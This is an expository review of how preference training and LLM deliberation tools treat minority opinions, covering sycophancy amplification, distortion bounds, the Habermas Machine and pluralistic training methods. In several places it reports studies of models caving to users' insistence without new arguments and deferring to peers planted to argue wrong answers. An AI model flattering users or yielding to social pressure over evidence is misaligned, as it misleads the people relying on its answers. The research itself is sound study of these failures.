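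Raters can also share a bias. According to Skobelev and colleagues, a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues found that raters tend to favour text to which a base model (one with no training on human preferences) already gives a high probability, even when answers are equally correct. A reward model that fits such ratings perfectly will favour conventional answers too. Unusual views are already unlikely in the starting model's output, and the raters' bias puts them at a further disadvantage, which optimisation multiplies.

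Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes a behaviour more common. They were interested in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any behaviour, including expressing a minority's view. For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, the change is

*p* × (1 − *p*) × (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

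where *p* is how often the starting model shows the behaviour. *m*₁ is the average of e^(*r*/β) over the starting model's answers with the behaviour, and *m*₀ is the same average over its answers without it. Training makes the behaviour more common only if *m*₁ is larger. And if the starting model almost always or almost never shows it, *p* × (1 − *p*) is close to zero, which usually leaves training with little to amplify.

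When β is high, whether the minority's share grows or shrinks depends on whether its answers have a higher average reward than the majority's, but a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can matter more than the average when β is low. Suppose half of a starting model's answers express the majority's view, and each gets a reward of 1. The other half express the minority's view, and 90% of these get a reward of 0 while 10% get 3. The minority's share falls from 50% to 45% if β is 2, but rises to 85% if β is 0.5.

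Stronger optimisation favours whichever answers score highest, so it can favour a minority's view if the model sometimes expresses that view very well. The two-answer example leaves out this possibility because it allows only one way of expressing each view.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but doesn't create one. That is true of the direction in which the model moves. But when a group's share falls from 40% to 1.7%, the reward accurately records the 60/40 split, and β causes nearly all of the loss.

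### Whether the average person is better off

A company might not care about shares if its users were satisfied on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far a training method can fall short of that goal. They define a method's **distortion** as

best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could be getting only half of what they might have had.

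In their model, each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1. Each person chooses between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry formula, in which the gap in utility is multiplied by a number *s* that measures how reliably they choose what they prefer. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) If *s* is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 will choose the first 99.3% of the time.

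Since pooled comparisons don't fully reveal how much people care, some distortion is unavoidable. If each person makes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*s*/2) × (1 + e^(−*s*)) / (1 − e^(−*s*))

which is about 1.08 when *s* is 1 and 2.5 when *s* is 5. The bounds for large *s* look like this:

| Method | Free to leave the starting model | Has to stay near the starting model |
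|---|---|---|
| Best possible | about *s*/2 | about *s*/2 |
| Nash learning | about *s*/2 | about *s*/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about *s*, at most a multiple of *s*² | grows exponentially with *s*, or has no limit at all |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in the pooled comparisons, without using a reward. The last entry in the table depends on how the company picks the pairs that people compare. The distortion can grow exponentially if the company draws the two answers in a pair independently, and it can be unlimited if the draws are correlated.

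In the example behind the first row, a small group with strong feelings loses. Let *s* be 5, and suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special answer, and the majority chooses against it only about 62% of the time, so every comparison is roughly 50/50. Nobody could identify the special answer from the pooled data, even though its average utility is about 0.2 and every other answer's is 0.08.

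Maximising average utility would mean giving everyone the special answer, even though four in five people mildly prefer a different one. A method with high distortion here fails a minority with strong preferences, but it gives them no less than an equal vote would.

In their example for RLHF with a penalty, the loser is a very large majority. Suppose there are three answers, *s* is still 5, and people value them like this:

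| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nearly all the comparisons involve C. A wins about 3.2% of its comparisons with C, and B wins about 3.6%, because the 3% almost always choose B. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although people would choose A over B about 71% of the time. This would do no harm if the assistant could give C, but suppose the starting model hardly ever does, and the penalty stops training from changing that. The assistant then gives B rather than A. Average utility is 0.03, compared with 0.19 for A, and the 3% get the response they prefer at the expense of the other 97%.

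The welfare guarantees also do little to protect a minority's share of the answers. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, but Halpern and colleagues explain that when there is no penalty and one answer beats every other in a majority vote, it gives that answer all the time. The four cautious painkiller raters would get no share. Nash learning mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others. In the earlier cycle among replies X, Y and Z, it would give X and Z 40% of the time each and Y 20%.

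The guarantee is also an average over the whole population, so a group can do badly even when the guarantee holds. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28, so the best single mix of coffees for that group would have given its members 28% more utility. A method that could identify people's groups reduced the distortion to 1.08. Choosing among four coffees is very different from holding political opinions, partly because people who disagree about coffee can easily drink different ones.

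### What happens in trained models

These calculations assume that training reaches its target. Real training usually stops earlier. Xiao and colleagues say this reduces the bias but does not remove it, so its size has to be measured in actual models.

Skobelev and colleagues measured how varied the answers of four small models are. The two Gemma and two Qwen models had between 2 and 4 billion parameters and had already been trained to follow instructions. They gave the models questions from three large surveys of public opinion and values. They calculated the chance that two of a model's answers to the same question would match, and divided that by the chance that two people's answers would match. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do.

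Three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. This narrowing is substantial, since a drop in the minority's share from 40% to 1.7% in the painkiller example would produce a ratio of about 1.9. On programming problems, however, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so the models' solutions sometimes varied more than people's did. Training on more human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions, which suggests that language models don't inherently give narrow answers.

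The ratio doesn't show whose share shrank. A model that always gave one 10% minority's answer would score as badly as one that always gave another's, and worse than one that sometimes gave the majority's. The ratio also doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because Skobelev and colleagues didn't compare these models with versions from before that training.

Other studies they review come closer to isolating it. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied, both for a single text and across different texts, but found no meaningful difference for instruction following. Karouzos and colleagues (2026) followed several families of models through their training. Some lost the most variety during DPO, while others lost it earlier, when they learned to imitate example answers before any training on people's preferences.

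Some of the variety a model loses through optimisation has little to do with opinions. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and asked it for short stories about a doctor and a relative. The model kept reusing the same name for the doctor and the same relationship. This makes the stories dull, but no group of raters was pushing for a different name.

A technical fault can also look like preference collapse. *ECHO* (2026) studied models whose vocabulary collapsed during preference training even though they still ranked pairs of answers well. It traced the problem to a shift in the model's internal state that was the same for preferred and rejected answers, so the training objective hardly penalised it. Blocking this shift prevented the collapse for up to three times the usual amount of training. The effect appeared in experiments covering 17 families of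 base models. Across the runs, models that ranked answers more accurately tended to get worse marks from an outside judge, with a correlation of −0.78. A company that checked only whether its model agreed with the raters' choices could easily miss the problem.

Evidence on minority opinions is thinner. Xiao and colleagues cite Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 finding that models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion, which is what the formula predicts for a low β. Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on seven surveys and found that the simulated respondents differed less from each other than real ones did. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models standing in for members of particular identity groups can misrepresent those groups and understate the differences among their members. Understating those differences can hurt dissenters within a group even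 if the model represents the group's typical view well.

None of these three results shows how much of the loss comes from optimisation. A model could learn from other people's online writing about a group to portray its members as more alike than they are, before any rater sees an answer. Measuring optimisation's share would require training the same starting model on the same ratings with several values of β, then counting how often each version expressed the minority's view.

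### Do models become more coherent?

The coherence hypothesis predicts that people whose views don't fit will lose more as models become more coherent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that models are becoming more coherent. They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single utility function could explain each model's choices. Larger models had more consistent preferences, and a utility function explained their choices better.

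The results of such tests depend on how the questions are asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural values leading models appeared to hold were unstable when the question format changed, even though a model could be consistent within a single format.

Neither study measured whether minority raters lost influence as models became more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias. This suggests that coherence alone doesn't determine whose values a model has.

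The painkiller calculation separates the two more cleanly. The ratings and the reward are the same at every value of β, and the reward ranks the two replies consistently. The minority's share still falls from 40% to 1.7% as β falls from 1 to 0.1. The loss therefore comes from a setting the company chose, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

But users may want a different kind of consistency, where the same question always gets the same reply. With a β of 1, someone who asked the painkiller question twice would get conflicting replies 48% of the time. With a β of 0.1, the figure would be about 3%. A company whose customers complain about contradictory replies therefore has a reason to lower β, and each reduction shrinks the cautious raters' share further. This counts as pressure to suppress dissent, at least on questions where the company had meant to represent everyone. It comes from wanting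 predictable replies, so it would exist even if every rater's views were perfectly consistent.

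## Language models that summarise or reconcile many views

Suppose the company drops the ratings and asks the ten painkiller raters to explain their views in their own words. It then gives the ten paragraphs to a language model and asks for one policy everyone could accept. The model combines the views as it writes the policy, so no formula determines how much the four cautious people count.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *Position* that citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members, and that government agencies struggle to learn much from huge numbers of public comments. They think language models could take over the reading and sorting that teams of trained facilitators do now, but warn that preserving minority views in the summaries is difficult.

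### From opinions to a statement

A typical system works like this, and a view can drop out at every step:

1. People write down their opinions. Anyone the organisers didn't invite is missing, and so is any question they thought too inflammatory to ask.
2. A language model drafts one or more statements. It chooses which points to mention, and a point that appears in none of the drafts can't win a vote.
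3. People rate the drafts, or a second model predicts how they would rate them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The predictions may be poor for people with unusual views.
4. People criticise the winning draft and the model revises it. This helps dissenters only if they notice what is missing and take the trouble to complain.
5. Somebody uses the final text. A reader who sees only "we believe" won't know that two people objected.

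*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system for the second step, a model trained to write statements that small groups of British participants would agree with. In one example, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits because of pollution and accidents. Another was happy with the higher limits but wanted to reduce some of the lower ones, such as the 30 mph limit in built-up areas. The third thought the limits were mainly fine.

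The model wrote that the group considered speed limits "currently appropriate" and wanted stricter enforcement and more education about fuel use and pollution. Two of the three people had asked for a lower limit somewhere. The statement left this out, though it kept some of the first person's reasons for it. Bakker and colleagues picked the example at random from their divisive questions, so it may not be unusual, but one example can't show how often this happens.

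### Leaving an opinion out on purpose

Bakker and colleagues also silently withheld one or two people's written opinions from the model in groups of five, then asked all five people to rate the statement it wrote. Those whose opinions were withheld agreed with the statement less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated its quality about the same.

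This is the plainest form of **exclusion**. The average loss of half a point probably understates what a lone dissenter loses, because on about half of the questions everyone in the group was on the same side, so somebody else's paragraph would often have made the missing person's point. Judging by the quality ratings, an organisation that asked people only whether a summary was well written would probably not notice that it had ignored some of them.

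The system wrote 16 drafts for each question and chose one using predictions of how much each group member would agree with it. Bakker and colleagues compared selection rules that maximised the group's average agreement, the agreement of its least satisfied member, or the product of everyone's agreement. They found no reliable difference between the rules in how satisfied the average or least satisfied member was.

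This fits poorly with the rival hypothesis that who loses depends on the chosen rule or the data. One possible explanation is that the drafts all came from the same model and were too similar for the choice between them to matter. If so, the drafting had settled most of the dispute before any rule was applied.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a more elaborate system on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

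The participants, usually in groups of five, wrote their opinions privately. The system drafted 16 statements, and a smaller model predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined these rankings with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by majority vote. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method in effect ignores the narrowest majority. The system repeated this process to produce several statements, which the participants ranked themselves. They then criticised the winner, and the system used their critiques to write new versions.

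The Schulze method can treat a contested sentence differently from a rule that maximises average agreement. Suppose five people each rate a draft 5 out of 7, and adding one sentence would raise three of the ratings to 6 and lower the other two to 2. The average would fall from 5 to 4.4, so that rule would leave the sentence out. The Schulze method would include it, because three of the five people prefer the draft with it.

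The measurements by Tessler and colleagues don't show that the Habermas Machine favours majorities. They used embeddings of the texts to place each opinion and statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree". The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. If the majority's opinions were at 100 on the line and the minority's at 0, the statement would have moved from 71 to 64.

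The revised text gives the majority slightly less weight than its share of the group. But the measure only covers how far a text leans for or against a proposal, so a statement could have exactly the right lean and still leave out the minority's reasons. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) summarises these findings, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

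Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. In a separate experiment, they preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and the promise of a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Outside judges saw no clear difference in how fairly the machine's and mediators' statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

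People's own opinions tended to move towards the majority, while the text moved towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. The share of unanimous groups in one set rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions, with no mediator, came no closer together.

Dissenters seem more likely to have been persuaded than pressured into silence. Everyone wrote in private, so they had less reason to hold back than judges who have to work with their colleagues. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements didn't move further towards the majority, and minority views sometimes gained support. In a virtual assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. However, the surveys came immediately after the discussions,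 so they can't show whether the changes lasted.

### Summaries of a thousand opinions

Ordinary models represent minority views less well when they summarise much larger groups. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models summarise Americans' answers to ten questions about technology and public policy. They trained a small model on human ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each person's opinion.

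For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and defined minorities in two ways. The first was people who said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented these people less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and by about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. The second was opinions that a program found unusual in content, for which the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Across all ten questions, the gap for unusual opinions averaged 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen opinions.

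Zhu and colleagues also report that the order of the opinions affects the summaries, but their test doesn't support this. With two of the models, they compared how well the summaries represented opinions at different places in the list and found no consistent pattern.

It isn't clear that these minorities were discounted. The gaps are small, and the judging model's scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48. The model might also be worse at matching unusual opinions to a summary, even when the summary includes them.

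A perfectly proportional summary would probably show a gap too. If 2% of people hold a view and it gets 2% of the text, each of them will find less of their opinion in the summary than someone in the majority will. Some omissions are also harmless, such as leaving out of a national summary that one person uses AI to help ferment kombucha. But another person thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race. Few people would make that argument, but a policymaker might still want to know about it.

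These results are compatible with those for the Habermas Machine because Tessler and colleagues compared a minority's share of the text with its share of the group, while Zhu and colleagues measured how well the text covered each person. The people in Zhu and colleagues' study also had no chance to criticise a draft, the step that increased the minority's weight in the Habermas Machine.

### The rule a model follows when nobody chooses one

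A summary is hard to audit because nobody can say exactly what a fair one would contain. Choosing one option for two people is easier to check. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models cases like this one, in which two users rate five options:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
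| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two ratings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, but it would leave the first user almost as unhappy as possible. Option D is best for whichever user is less satisfied. When the users let the model decide how to combine their ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose C and Claude Sonnet 5 chose D.

Du used 1,200 cases in which the two rules conflict, half with random ratings and half with real ratings of films. If the prompt simply asked for a recommendation, the models gave one at least 93% of the time without first asking how to weigh the two users. This is how often their recommendations matched the option with the highest total:

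| | Random ratings, no instructions | Random ratings, model may choose the rule | Film ratings, no instructions | Film ratings, model may choose the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Nearly all the other recommendations matched the option that was best for the less satisfied user.

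When Du told the models which rule to apply, they picked the correct option in all 1,500 trials, so their differences didn't come from misapplying the rules. They differed only when the choice of rule was left to them. A user who gets a recommendation would have little reason to suspect that another reasonable rule would have produced a different one. A company that chooses a model also chooses how much protection the less satisfied person gets, probably without knowing it.

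The company also couldn't reliably tell its users which rule the model follows. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured the option with the highest total rating far more often with random ratings than with film ratings. Repeating the same prompt changed the chosen option in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

This fits the rival hypothesis, except that nobody deliberately chose the rule here.

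When the users said that the model shouldn't decide how to trade off their preferences, the three models together recommended an option in only one of the conflicting cases. In the rest, they almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked the users to choose. They still usually made a recommendation when both users had the same favourite.

A model can ask two people choosing a restaurant how to weigh their views, but it can't ask everyone when it summarises 10,000 comments. The organisers would have to choose the rule for weighing them in advance. The model also has more discretion in summarising comments, because there are no totals to check its choices against.

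### When a model reads its peers' answers

Models also increasingly consult other models before they answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this leads them to ignore a correct minority. A "representative" model read the answers of five peers and then gave its own. The researchers secretly instructed some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer, and varied the number of these peers, their capability, and the length and style of their arguments.

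These are the results for two of the models on questions about gender identity, where a short passage contained the answer:

| Peers told to argue for a wrong answer | GPT-4o's accuracy | Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 83% |
| 1 | 93% | 81% |
| 2 | 91% | 65% |
| 3 | 66% | 40% |
| 4 | 50% | 27% |
| 5 | 39% | 20% |

A wrong majority often overrode a correct minority. In one case, two peers gave the correct answer and three gave the wrong one. Qwen gave the majority's answer, and its explanation mentioned following "the majority of the responses". A reasoning model, o4-mini, did somewhat better. On similar questions about race, three misleading peers reduced its accuracy from 99% to 88%, and GPT-4o's from 99% to 79%.

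The length of an argument also mattered. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on questions whose passage contained the answer. More capable peers were also more persuasive. In one case, a single peer running a larger model persuaded a smaller model of a wrong answer, even though four other peers gave the correct one. If models read human opinions in the same way, people who write briefly or clumsily would lose influence whether or not they were in the minority.

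This is limited evidence for several reasons. The prompt told the representative model to base its answer on its peers' responses, so it deferred to them partly because it was following instructions. The misleading peers' answers were deliberately false, and the models are now old.

More importantly, every question had a right answer. If three people want to give out the number of tablets and two don't, a model that sides with the three overrides the two but doesn't necessarily make a mistake. A second misleading peer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by two percentage points, while a third lowered it by 25. It would be worrying if a model treated opinions like this, because 40% of a group would have very little influence and 60% would have a great deal. But the first two peers may have had little effect because GPT-4o could identify their answers as wrong, which it couldn't do in a dispute about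 values.

### Whether to show the disagreement

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that assistants should make disagreement visible in each conversation. They worry about models that agree with whoever they are talking to. Such a model might reflect every opinion in society across millions of conversations, yet show hardly any user a view other than their own.

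Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 short conversations in which a user made a debatable claim and then insisted on it without giving a new argument. The model moved towards the user's view 73% of the time. Coders judged that it had good reasons for 18% of these changes and had simply given in for 49%. The 49% figure may be too high because the coders counted unclear cases as giving in.

This pressure favours whoever is in the conversation over people who aren't there to object, so a dissenter who talks to the assistant may find that it readily agrees with them. The experiment involved one user at a time, so it provides only indirect evidence about systems that combine many views.

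There are more direct objections to writing consensus statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. Bakker and colleagues had the more practical worry that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous or use it to justify actions the group never approved.

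However, Tessler and colleagues point out that juries, negotiators and people signing a contract have to agree on one text before they can act. Such a text need not hide a dispute. In 41% of the rounds where Bakker and colleagues' groups started out divided, their system wrote a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. People can also endorse a statement because they think it describes the discussion fairly, even if they disagree with parts of it.

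A statement can also report disagreement without contradicting itself, just as a court can publish dissents alongside its ruling. An example is "Most of us would give out the number, but some of us think it would do harm."

The pressure to leave dissent out comes from asking a system to maximise agreement. As in the example of the contested sentence, a draft can score better by omitting a point that some members feel strongly about, even if most of the group wants to include it. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

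A single consensus statement seems a poor choice for a summary meant to inform officials, because such a summary doesn't need to win everyone's approval. *Habermolt* (2026) describes two alternatives. Pol.is, an online discussion platform, groups people by how they vote on each other's comments and shows where the groups disagree. Fish and colleagues developed a way to choose several statements that together represent people's opinions in proportion.

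Showing disagreement can mislead readers too. A summary that gives each view one paragraph makes a view held by 2% of people look as common as one held by 60%, unless it includes the numbers. Sometimes the disagreement doesn't help the reader, as with the parent whose child has swallowed the tablets.

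## Training methods that keep disagreement, and what they cost

A summary can report that some people objected, but an assistant that gets the painkiller question has to give a reply. Standard training produces one reward from everyone's choices and one model for every user, and strong optimisation makes that model give the top-scoring reply nearly every time. Researchers have tried changing each of these features. Some use several rewards, some prioritise the worst-off group, some choose the reply by chance, and some give different users different models.

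### Several rewards instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward models, called an ensemble, and give each one a weight. They aim for pairwise calibration, which means that for any two replies, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher should match the share of people who prefer it. An ensemble would match the painkiller raters exactly if one reward model, with a weight of 0.6, scored giving the number of tablets higher and another, with a weight of 0.4, scored the helpline higher. The company can then train a separate model on each reward model.

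They measure the error as the average of

(ensemble's share − people's share)²

over prompts and pairs of replies. A single reward has to put all its weight on one reply, so its error on the painkiller pair is at least 0.4² = 0.16.

The number of rewards a company needs depends on how much error it will accept, not on how many people there are. Suppose it picks *k* people at random and builds a reward for each that reproduces that person's preferences. If a share *p* of the population prefers the first reply, the share among the *k* people has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). So at least one choice of *k* people has an average squared error of 1/(4*k*) or less. With 25 rewards that is 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. Halpern and colleagues prove a result of this kind, and also that finding a perfectly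 calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case.

A random sample can still miss small groups. If 2% of people hold a view, 25 people chosen at random will include none of them about 60% of the time. Leaving them out adds only 0.02² = 0.0004 to the error on a pair where they disagree with everyone else, so a company tracking the average error would hardly notice.

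Halpern and colleagues built ensembles of up to eight rewards for four public datasets, training each new reward on the errors the earlier ones left. They compared the ensembles with the best possible single reward, which always picks the reply the majority prefers. Two to four rewards were enough to beat it on every dataset, and the gains tapered off at around six.

This comparison is a little unfair to single rewards because it treats them only as rankings. It counts a reward that scores the number slightly above the helpline as predicting that everyone prefers the number, but under the Bradley–Terry formula the same reward can correctly predict that 60% do. The real advantage of an ensemble is that each reward can represent a consistent outlook, so one that favors caution about painkillers can also favor caution about mixing medicines.

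But these outlooks may not be ones that anyone holds. Suppose half of people rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. People then split 50/50 on every pair. They would also split 50/50 on every pair if half ranked the replies B, A, C and half C, A, B. Reply B is nobody's favourite in the first case and half the population's favourite in the second, but an ensemble trained only on pairwise comparisons can't distinguish the two.

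The ensemble weakens the coherence hypothesis because each model can be perfectly consistent while the set keeps the disagreement. A company has to choose between views only if it uses one model for everyone.

### Three things "keeping disagreement" can mean

A company with several models still has to decide what a user sees. In a 2024 roadmap to pluralistic alignment, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims, which lead to different behaviour on the painkiller question:

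- **Overton pluralism** means showing the range of reasonable views. The assistant would explain why some people would give the number and others wouldn't.
- **Steerable pluralism** means adopting a view on request. A user or a hospital could ask for the cautious version.
- **Distributional pluralism** means matching the population. The assistant would withhold the number in 40% of its replies.

Success at one aim doesn't imply success at the others, and researchers measure them differently.

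For the first aim, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates coverage from validity. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model mentions, and validity is the share of the views it mentions that people support. If people hold four views and a model lists those four plus four it made up, its coverage is 100% but its validity is 50%. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with better coverage tended to score somewhat lower on political neutrality, so neutral wording doesn't guarantee coverage.

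Prompts steer some models' values more reliably than others. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested how far prompts could move models towards or away from 32 values. Phi-4 and Claude-4 moved little, especially when the prompt asked them to give a value less importance. GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and several others responded more consistently. These models are no longer current, but *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports more generally that models become harder to steer towards diverse perspectives during post-training, the stage that includes learning from human preferences. Even when a prompt produces a large shift, people who hold the value might not recognise the model's version of it.

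For the third aim, *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method that generates personas and their perspectives, then uses them to predict how a population would answer survey questions. On four models, the gap between predicted and real answers was 8.4% to 26.4% smaller than with an earlier method, Modular Pluralism. The new method predicts opinions better, which is different from representing them. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) makes a related distinction between emulating a population one respondent at a time and estimating its opinions. A model could correctly estimate that 40% of people favour caution and still give every user the number.

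### Putting the worst-off group first

Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF in 2024. The method sorts raters into groups, fits a separate reward *r*ᵤ for each group *u*, and trains the model to maximise

the lowest value, over all groups, of (average *r*ᵤ − β × KL(π, π₀))

The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. This objective applies the maximin idea from judgment aggregation to training, and it likewise ignores how many people are in each group. Suppose each painkiller camp values its preferred reply at 1 and the other at 0. Ignoring the penalty, the model should give each reply half the time, whether the camps are 60% and 40% or 97% and 3%. In the second case, this gives the majority far less weight than its share of people.

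Groups can also gain under this objective by seeming hard to please. If the cautious camp pretended to value its preferred reply at only 0.5, the model would have to give that reply two-thirds of the time to satisfy both camps equally. Raters could do this by choosing their favourite less consistently, whereas under ordinary pooled training they would exaggerate by choosing it more consistently.

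MaxMin-RLHF has a more practical weakness when the worst-off group is also small. It learns each group's reward only from that group's ratings, as Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) point out in *SharedRep-RLHF*. The error in that reward shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of ratings, so a group that provides 1% of the data has an error about ten times as large as it would if it had provided all of it. Training may then optimize the model for preferences the group doesn't hold. In one of their experiments on film reviews, the minority had to make up about 20% of the raters before it did roughly as well as the majority.

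Their solution is to learn a set of features from everyone's ratings and use each group's own ratings only to decide how much weight that group gives to each feature. They tested this on film reviews and on school mathematics problems, where the minority wanted explanations that proceed by guiding questions. These are the minority's average scores:

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
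|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With the true rewards, the minority would have scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics. Sharing features helped most when the minority was very small, but MaxMin did better on mathematics once the minority reached 15%, possibly because the group then had enough data of its own for a separate reward to describe it better than the shared features could.

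The groups were artificial, and their tastes overlapped. On reviews, for example, both liked brevity. A group whose values have little in common with anyone else's would gain less from other people's data. If the coherence hypothesis is right, such a group would also lose most often.

### Finding the groups

MaxMin-RLHF and its successor require each rater's group, or at least an estimate of it. Demographic labels are a poor guide because people of the same age and nationality often disagree. Grouping people by their ratings removes the need for these labels but introduces other errors.

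In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach with 60 simulated raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. They clustered the ratings and trained a reward for each cluster. Agreement with the raters' choices rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

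This is weak evidence that separate rewards protect minority views. The ordinary reward model did worse than guessing, which suggests that it was a poor baseline. The researchers also programmed the raters as three equal groups of 20, though they call one of the resulting clusters the majority. The clusters matched the true groups only moderately well, even though the groups preferred answers of different lengths, which is an easy difference to detect. Differences over privacy or religion would probably be harder to find, and a company that looked for them would be collecting sensitive information about its raters.

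### Leaving the choice to chance

A company could use a lottery over replies instead of sorting people into groups. Nash learning from human feedback aims for a mix of replies called a maximal lottery. If one reply is drawn from this mix and one from any other, a randomly chosen person will prefer the first at least half the time, counting ties as half. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves that a model trained to maximise its worst-case chance of winning such comparisons will reach the maximal lottery.

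This relaxes the requirement that collective preferences form a ranking, but, as with Nash learning, the assistant never gives the reply the cautious raters prefer when a majority prefers the number. The result can also change abruptly. If support for the number fell from 51% to 49%, the assistant would switch from always giving it to never giving it. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows similar sensitivity in an example with two language groups, and proposes choosing a lottery that does well under the worst plausible mix of the population. The social choice survey by Halpern and colleagues notes that adding exact copies of a reply doesn't affect a maximal lottery, but adding near-copies can.

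Random dictatorship is simpler. For each question, the company picks a rater at random and gives the reply that rater would choose. The cautious raters get the reply they prefer 40% of the time, which matches their share of the raters.

Nobody can gain by lying under this rule. A rater's answer matters only when the lottery picks that rater, and then a false answer produces a reply they like less. Lying can't change the rater's odds of being picked or the result when someone else is picked. The manipulation theorems for ordinary voting rules don't apply here because the result depends on chance. But a rule can be immune to lying without protecting minorities. In the setting that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, a separate majority vote on every question is also immune to lying, and the minority loses every vote.

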